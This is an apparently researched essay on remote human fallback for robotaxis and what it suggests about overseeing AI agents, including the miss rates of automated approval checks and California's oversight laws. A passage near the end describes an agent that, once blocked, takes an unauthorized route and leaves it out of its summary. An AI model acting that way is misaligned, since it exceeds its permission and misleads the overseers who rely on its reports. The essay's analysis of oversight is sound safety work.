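The last row is only a rough guide, since a batch of 100 needs 100 people if nobody is to wait. Daw and colleagues warn that the approximation is unreliable when batches are infrequent. Their main results are that the staff needed grows more slowly than the number of batches but in direct proportion to their size, and that a company that accounts for batches only by raising its estimate of average demand will always hire too few people. For example, Los Angeles has about 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only about 1.8 times as many operators in their model. Doubling the size of every batch would double the staff needed in both cities.

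Remote driving leaves much less room for sharing staff. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates freight vehicles that people drive remotely for whole trips, and the savings come from the breaks between trips. With 0.6 operators per vehicle, or fewer than two vehicles per operator, the labor cost fell by 40%, but losses from waiting rose steeply below that ratio. Waymo has about 43 vehicles per assistant.

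### What 20,000 cars would need

In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report from the news site Semafor that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Semafor cited unnamed sources, and Waymo did not immediately comment (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). At its February staffing ratio, Waymo would need about 467 assistants on duty at any time, and nearly 2,000 full-time employees to cover every shift.

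The table below shows the estimated cost of different levels of staffing. It assumes that assistants cost $30 an hour, including benefits and overhead, and that each car drives as far as Waymo's did in February, so 20,000 cars would drive about 1.4 billion miles a year. The second and third rows use the invented request rate and answer time from the earlier example.

| Basis for staffing 20,000 cars | Assistants on duty | Cost per year | Cost per mile |
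|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's ratio in February 2026 | 467 | $123 million | 8.8 cents |
| Independent requests, one per car every two hours | 111 | $29 million | 2.1 cents |
| Independent requests, ten times rarer | 17 | $4.5 million | 0.3 cents |
| 4,000 cars in one city ask at once, all answered within five minutes | 400 | $105 million | 7.6 cents |

Waymo's actual cost is probably different, because half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where wages are lower. At $10 an hour, the first row would come to 2.9 cents a mile, or about 29 cents a ride at February's ratio of rides to miles. At $50 an hour, it would come to 14.7 cents a mile, or about $1.47 a ride.

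Making requests ten times rarer reduces the staff needed for ordinary days from 111 to 17. It doesn't change the last row, because a power cut would still make the cars in that city request help at the same time. The company would therefore save more by enabling its cars to cross intersections without remote help when the traffic lights are out than by reducing everyday requests further. It could also train depot workers to help during emergencies, or accept a ten-minute wait, which would halve the staff needed to 200.

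Spreading the fleet over more cities helps too. A power cut usually affects one city, so assistants who normally serve 15 cities can all turn to the one in trouble. Each assistant could therefore cover more cars as the fleet expands to new cities, even if the software didn't improve. Expansion doesn't help with a faulty software update, which could stop every car in every city at once.

### The incentive to remove the last helpers

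On these assumptions, going from 467 assistants to 17 would save about $118 million a year, while removing the last 17 would save another $4.5 million, or about $220 per car. If those 17 people prevented one incident a year that would otherwise cost the company $5 million in lost service, legal claims or permit restrictions, the savings would cover their cost. The financial pressure to reduce human help is therefore strong at first but weakens as fewer assistants remain, which agrees with what Cruise's chief executive said about his own fleet in 2023. Large robotaxi fleets will probably keep some assistants for a long time, if only to prevent such incidents.

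The incentive is stronger where each job earns less. At $30 an hour, 1.8 minutes of help costs about 90 cents. A taxi passenger may hardly notice that amount, but it would use up nearly all of the $1 that Coco earns per order in its executive's hypothetical example. Small fleets have a similar problem, because keeping one person on duty around the clock costs about $263,000 a year however few cars the fleet has. That is $13 per car for a fleet of 20,000 and more than $2,600 per car for a fleet of 100, so a small operator has much more reason to share remote staff with other companies or try to do without them.

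## Laws that require or assume a remote human

A robotaxi company in California can't dismiss all its remote staff, however good its software becomes. Since July 1, 2026, state law has required companies with driverless cars to run an emergency phone line that a remote human answers within 30 seconds, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), an article by the law firm Holland & Knight. Emergency services can call the line whenever the company's cars are on public roads. A remote operator must also be able to immobilize a car, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), a bill analysis.

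This duty applies even if the cars never request help, so it puts a modest version of the normative permanence view into law. A person would still have to answer the fire department even if an AI model someday handled the cars' requests.

California's rules cover only vehicles on its public roads. Texas, Germany, the United Kingdom and China have separate laws, so a company may be allowed to remove remote humans in one place but not in another.

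### When the safety driver may leave

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to drive at least 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver at the wheel before it can test cars without one. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles without a driver before the company can deploy driverless cars. For heavy trucks, each minimum is 500,000 miles, most of which a company may drive in other states.

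The 50,000-mile minimum for cars is low. Ten test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would reach it in 50 days. Teoh and colleagues calculated that human drivers have about four crashes per million miles. At that rate, an ordinary driver would have about an 80% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash.

The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For a driverless fleet, this must describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, how they train, and the average and maximum delays. Tesla, which gave Senator Markey no delay figures, would have to give them to California to get a driverless permit. The safety case does not have to include how often the cars request help.

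The California DMV has also stopped collecting disengagement reports, the data that Daw and colleagues used to estimate staffing. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little useful information about safety. Companies now report system failures and immobilized vehicles instead. The state will therefore have better data on how often cars need rescuing than on how often they need advice.

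The DMV can also order a company to put a test driver or support staff back in its cars, and it can limit a fleet's size, roads or hours. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

California lawmakers tried to permanently require a human safety operator on board heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their bills in 2023 and 2024.

### What remote staff must be able to do

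The DMV's rules for remote staff apply to both test cars and cars in commercial service.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A state permit in the person's name | Company training and certification for each type of request |
| License | Held for three years, with limits on violations and crashes | Valid, with no country specified |
| Power to stop the car | Required | Required |
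| Vehicles per person | No limit | No limit, but the company must explain how it decides how many assistants it needs |

The California DMV defines remote assistance and remote driving as J3016 does, having adopted those definitions after companies objected to its earlier draft. But it requires that a remote assistant be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there, which Shi and colleagues call remote intervention. California thus doesn't let a company limit its assistants to suggestions that the software may reject, though it accepts the industry's distinction between advising and driving.

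The rules don't require assistants to watch the cars, so the power to stop a car is useful only if someone notices a problem. They also don't exclude Waymo staff in the Philippines who hold a valid driver's license.

Supporters of these rules want a person who can be held accountable. The DMV has each remote driver's name, and companies must keep records of which assistants are certified for which requests. But when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the police send the notice to the manufacturer. A named assistant may help investigators find out what happened, but the company still answers for the violation.

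### The attempt to set a ratio

In 2026, State Senator Dave Cortese proposed a much stricter law, SB 1246. The March version required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis, and the May version required at least one for every five. Both required all remote staff to work in the United States and hold a California driver's license.

The table applies those ratios to Waymo's whole fleet in February 2026, assuming a labor cost of $30 an hour. The bill would have applied only to the cars in California.

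| Staffing | People on duty for 3,000 cars | Labor cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own level | About 70 | About $0.90 |
| One person per five cars | 600 | About $7.60 |
| One person per three cars | 1,000 | About $12.60 |

If the ratio applied only to cars on the move, the figures in the last two rows would fall by nearly half. Even so, the proposal would have reversed most of the labor savings from moving human fallback out of the car. At the May ratio, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need 4,000 people on duty, which would require nearly 17,000 full-time employees.

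The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) cites a study by Bogg and Birrell on how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. Supervisors did best with five vehicles and could handle brief surges of up to nine. With three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene unnecessarily. The March ratio might therefore have made supervision worse as well as more expensive.

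The study measured how well people watch vehicles, so it is good evidence for limiting the number of cars a remote supervisor watches. It provides little evidence about how many cars can share one of Waymo's assistants, who answer questions instead. The bill applied the same ratio to remote drivers and assistants. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, objects that these jobs are very different and that the bill imposed arbitrary requirements when it could have set performance standards.

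The ratio would make more sense if the state wanted someone to watch every car, but the law would have to require that watching. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the ratio with 600 people who only wait for requests. A person watching five cars might have noticed the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered, but it is uncertain whether a supervisor could react in time at freeway speed.

The committee recommended removing the ratio. It argued that the technology would improve, that the research suggested one person could safely handle more cars, and that lawmakers should first see how the 30-second phone rule worked. The first reason is the strongest, because a ratio set by statute would stay the same even if each car needed help a tenth as often.

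### Someone for the police to call

Cortese's supporters had a stronger case on emergencies. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, quotes him as saying that first responders need "a direct line to someone who can act".

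Waymo's filing lists about 1,500 stops, which the same press release mistakenly reports as the number of vehicles that stalled. The mistake makes the breakdown look larger, but the long wait on the phone is still a serious failure.

Preventing such a wait also doesn't require a high staffing ratio. If each of the 31 calls had lasted ten minutes, together they would have taken about five hours. A few people assigned only to these calls could have answered them promptly unless most came at once. A rule on how quickly calls must be answered addresses this failure directly, and a company can meet it with fewer people as its operations improve.

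A phone line works best for a car that is already stuck. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 900 meters in 30 seconds, before anyone has explained the problem. Four months after the line became mandatory, police had to block a Waymo that tried to pass their traffic break. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with the company about the incident.

Newsom signed SB 1246 on September 30, 2026, without a ratio. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the official summary of the final law, whose provisions take effect on July 1, 2028:

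- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a license valid for driving in California.
- Companies must immediately send a local technician after a crash or when emergency services request one.
- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they run at once.
- For commercial vehicles without manual controls, remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral, move it as an official directs or switch it off.
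- Companies must report their response times every quarter, and the DMV must publish summaries.

The location rule's main effect is to stop companies from moving remote driving abroad later. It would not force any of the seven companies in Markey's inquiry to move staff. Tesla is the only one of the seven with remote drivers, and they already work in the United States. Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines because the final law leaves assistants out of the rule.

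The bill's sponsor, the union SEIU California, had wanted it to cover assistants too, partly to protect jobs. The union argued that because robotaxis replace American drivers, the new remote jobs should be in the United States. Senator Markey's office argues that distance creates risks for safety, security and privacy. A location rule would keep the jobs in the country, but it is a crude way to reduce delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is only a tenth of a second longer from its overseas centers, and a regulator concerned about delay could limit it wherever the staff work.

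The duty to send technicians may affect staffing more. An early version of the bill required them to reach the scene within ten minutes. Opponents pointed out that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes and that some highway incidents are more than an hour away. The final law leaves response times to guidelines that the DMV must adopt by July 2028. Shorter times would require more crews spread across the state. Better software would reduce the number of callouts, but a company would still need technicians close enough to respond to the rest.

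The communications rule is weaker than an earlier provision on staffing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), the July version of the bill required enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. The summary of the final law mentions communications capacity instead. If that is all the law requires, a company could comply with enough connections for a blackout but too few people to use them.

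### Proposals in Washington

Federal lawmakers proposed both stricter rules and a law that could sweep California's aside.

| Proposal in Congress | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Markey's promised bill on remote operators | Set standards for location, delay and qualifications, and require reports |
| AV Safety Data Act | Require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries |
| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Require a 24-hour emergency hotline, and federal standards for how cars support first responders |
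| SELF DRIVE Act | Create a national framework that overrides state and local rules on autonomous vehicles |

On March 31, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office promised to introduce the first of these soon, and its outline of the bill had no staffing ratio. Holland & Knight's November article covers federal action on robotaxis and first responders but doesn't mention Markey's bill, a weak sign that the bill had made little progress. The law firm thought Congress was unlikely to act on the hotline bill before its term ended, although lawmakers might later include it in a larger transportation bill.

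The AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in January, would give outsiders official mileage figures for calculating crash rates. The reporting it describes would not show how often people help the cars.

The SELF DRIVE Act matters most to whether companies can remove the last remote worker. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff reviewed in April would override all state and local rules on autonomous vehicles. If Congress passed that version, companies might no longer have to provide the phone line and technicians that California requires, unless federal rules also required them. The committee's staff were unsure whether the bill would pass.

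The US Department of Transportation's national strategy, published in September 2026, includes plans to start work on performance standards for automated driving but imposes no new duties. In July, NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The agency can already act against unsafe vehicles, so federal pressure to keep a human available doesn't depend entirely on a new law.

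### Sidewalks and homes

Arizona requires an agent to actively monitor each delivery robot, which is stricter, at least on paper, than California's rules for robotaxis. In California, a remote assistant must be able to stop the car but does not have to watch it. The difference is hard to justify by risk, since a delivery robot at walking pace can do far less damage than a two-ton car.

Arizona's rule could preserve human oversight in name only, depending on what "actively monitors" means. If glancing at a map of 50 robots is enough, the rule preserves a job but does little to protect pedestrians. If the person must watch live video, the rule limits how many robots one person can cover, even though it doesn't specify a number.

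California's rules for remote drivers cover motor vehicles on public roads, so they don't apply to humanoids in the home. A 1X employee who steers NEO around a kitchen doesn't need the permit, driving record or fatigue plan that a robotaxi's remote driver needs. The rules also don't require anyone to be on call if the robot freezes while holding a hot iron. The owner has to rely on 1X's promises about who can connect and what they can see, and on whatever general privacy, consumer and product liability law applies.

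## What robot fallback shows about oversight of AI agents

AI agents raise much the same staffing question as robots. An agent is a program that uses a language model to act as well as answer, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. A person can approve each action, watch the agent work or wait for it to request help. If oversight of agents follows the same pattern as oversight of robots, people will move through these roles in that order, and each person will then look after more and more agents.

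Robots followed this sequence only loosely. Robotaxis mostly skipped the stage in which a person approves every step. Safety drivers watched the car but didn't approve each turn, because a moving car can't wait for permission, whereas an AI agent usually can.

### From driving levels to agent levels

Most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 apply ideas about automated driving to software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's driving levels (J3016) to AI agents in 2025, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Conffab's *The 5 levels of AI agent autonomy* (2025) does the same for programming agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites J3016 as an example of how levels can serve as a basis for regulation, and traces the idea of levels to a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea machines.

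In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define levels by what the user does. At the first level the user directs every action, and at the fifth the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Their examples of the fifth level include Voyager, which plays Minecraft. *Defining AI Agents*, however, states that no fully autonomous agent is in operation yet. Both can be right, because a product can limit its user to an off switch regardless of how well the software works alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore rates what an agent can do separately from what its owner lets it do.

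Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, draws a lesson from it about how long AI agents will take to become dependable. He predicted a "decade of agents" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* quotes his argument about a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, so a good demonstration comes long before a dependable product. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* replies that many of the remaining problems look like they can be solved quickly.

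Karpathy also said agents could not yet do the work of an employee or intern. That claim is at least partly out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself. Karpathy's argument about reliability could still hold, since an agent can complete most long tasks and fail badly at a few.

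### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent, as the analogy with robots predicts.

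Part of the difference may be that these users trusted the agent from the start. The approval data covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was a heavy user, averaging about five a day. Users also interrupt for reasons other than oversight. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

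Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops are to request approval or confirmation. Many of an agent's questions are about what the user wants, whereas a robotaxi asks how to complete a trip to a destination the passenger has already chosen.

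A person who decides what a program should do is like a passenger choosing a destination, and neither is providing human fallback. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates, from about 400,000 sessions, that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A count of questions or interventions that doesn't separate planning from execution will make agents seem to need rescue more often than they do.

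Robotaxis request help when a scene is hard, but agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models had less human involvement on harder tasks. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### When a program gives the approval

In August 2026 Anthropic made automated approval of Claude Code's actions the default for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that blocks actions it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and allows the rest. This is the programming equivalent of having an AI model, instead of a person, answer a robotaxi's requests for help.

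Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would have approved nearly all of them too, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor, gives better evidence. The vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells in which person and program disagreed, and the other two cells can be calculated by subtraction.

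| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the program caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the program alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the program blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were least useful where a backup was necessary. They also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

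The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people stop paying attention when they have to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that the program would still miss 11% of such commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

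How much the 11% matters depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous (an assumed figure), a company whose agents ran a million commands a day would see 100 dangerous ones, and about 11 would get past the program. Rare failures add up in the same way across large robotaxi fleets.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own setting, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages exclude unflagged sessions.

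### Costly attention and commercial pressure

Google had a similar problem with human attention in its early self-driving cars. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) quotes the journalist John Markoff's account of how Google lent the cars to employees for their commutes and recorded what they did while the software drove. Google then stopped designing a car that would occasionally need human oversight and turned to a slow one without a steering wheel or pedals. Like Anthropic, Google removed a task that people did badly instead of trying to make them do it better.

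The commercial pressure to reduce human involvement is similar too. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025) observes that driverless trucks are a less attractive investment if the company must pay someone to sit in each one. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Some of that gap may exist because the most active programmers adopted auto mode first.

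With AI agents, though, the customer does the supervising and can stop. A robotaxi passenger can't remove the safety monitor, and a company that does so must answer to a regulator. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Many users had stopped approving their agents' actions before anyone published a test of whether that was safe.

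### How many agents one person can look after

Nuro, the self-driving company, also uses agents to improve its driving software. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer there says he usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks on them when he needs to. He still reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking every action when the agent works on live systems. These users stop approving some types of action and keep approving others, whereas robotaxi companies remove staff city by city.

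OpenAI's closest equivalent to vehicles per operator is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organization. A workday is counted as eight hours, so one agent running around the clock would account for three of those 3.1 agent-workdays. The figure isn't comparable with Waymo's 43 cars per assistant, because OpenAI's researchers do a lot of work besides supervising agents.

OpenAI also reports that, over six months of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People were therefore still steering much of the longer work, but the figure doesn't measure how much time they spent doing so. A researcher could look after many agents if each task needed a single five-minute correction, but not if each needed an hour of correction.

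Anthropic has published figures on how often humans intervene over time, which robotaxi companies have refused to do. Interventions per session among its own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is evidence for the scaffolding view as applied to agents, although sessions vary in length, so interventions per completed task would be a more informative measure.

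### Where agents differ from cars

A robotaxi in trouble can usually stop, and stopping usually limits the harm. Stopping an AI agent doesn't recall a message it has sent or restore a file it deleted without a backup. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four instructions, each followed by about ten actions. If the same share of those actions were irreversible, one would occur about every three sessions.

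Unlike a car in a freeway lane, an AI agent can wait overnight for a person, for example by holding an email until someone reads it. It can also work on a copy of the files. *Separating Capability from Permission* contrasts a change to stored code, which a programmer can reverse, with commands to a chemical plant. Having a person approve only the few irreversible actions therefore takes much less human work than having one approve everything, provided that something identifies those actions correctly.

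Agents also lack a good human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues could compare Waymo with human drivers because crashes per mile are measured for both, but nobody keeps an equivalent count of serious mistakes per thousand office tasks. Anthropic's testers provide a benchmark for one narrow job, reviewing commands, but they missed 86% of the dangerous ones, so an agent that did better could still be unsafe.

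Tests of AI agents are harder to keep current than tests of robotaxis. A robotaxi company owns the cars, employs the assistants and can test each software release for the streets it serves. Agent makers sell a model that customers connect to their own tools. Anthropic can't reliably link the requests it receives from such customers into whole sessions, and it may not see a later review. Even tests of a finished product go out of date quickly. When Anthropic published a comparison with OpenAI's automated check, OpenAI had released a new version the week before.

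Self-driving cars and AI agents can both make confident mistakes without asking for help. But when one approach is blocked, an agent may also try another that its user never authorized, and then write the only summary of the work that the user reads. If the agent doesn't recognize that it has exceeded its task, or leaves this out of the summary, a user who waits for it to ask for help won't find out. The user therefore needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit.

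### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. A programming agent doesn't fall into this class merely because it is an agent. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

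- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. An annotated edition of the law, also titled *Article 14*, gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I.

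Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Anthropic likewise advises policymakers against such a rule, saying it would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic would benefit from not having the rule, but its experiment supports the advice. The requirement for a safe stop is harder for an agent to meet than for a car, because a button that merely ends the program could leave a database half changed. A provider could comply by having the agent save its work in stages and ask before any irreversible step.

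*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that a duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is an example of such a cause. Telling reviewers about automation bias may help less than showing them fewer requests.

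### What to require before removing each check

If the robots' experience carries over to agents, each removal needs different evidence, and the company should decide in advance what would reverse it.

| Removal | Evidence to collect first | When to bring the person back |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | People and the automated check judge the same planted dangers, with irreversible actions counted separately | The agent gets a new model, tool or permission, or a harmful action passes the check |
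| Constant monitoring | Outside reviewers examine a random sample of sessions in which the agent did not ask for help | The sample contains an action outside the task that the agent did not report |
| One person for a few agents | A trial in which many agents request help at once, measuring waits and wrong answers | Waits pass a set limit, or answers get worse as the number of agents rises |

The log should record each request, who or what answered it, whether the answer changed the action and whether anyone could undo the result. It should also show what the agent did after a refusal, and it should separate questions about the user's wishes from requests for rescue.

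The rule for clean records from robotaxis also applies to AI agents. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one irreversible action in 10,000 is harmful, a company needs about 30,000 irreversible actions without any harm. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, it needs about 3.75 million actions in total. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent and its tools stay the same.

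Claude Code already returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This rule catches an agent that is blocked repeatedly, but not one whose harmful action passes the check. It may also return control late in a long session, when the testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. Asking the user to approve a revised plan might work better. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3% of its individual requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

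Restoring controls on one system can also shift work to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company that brings back human approval for one agent should check whether its staff have moved the same task to an agent that doesn't need approval.
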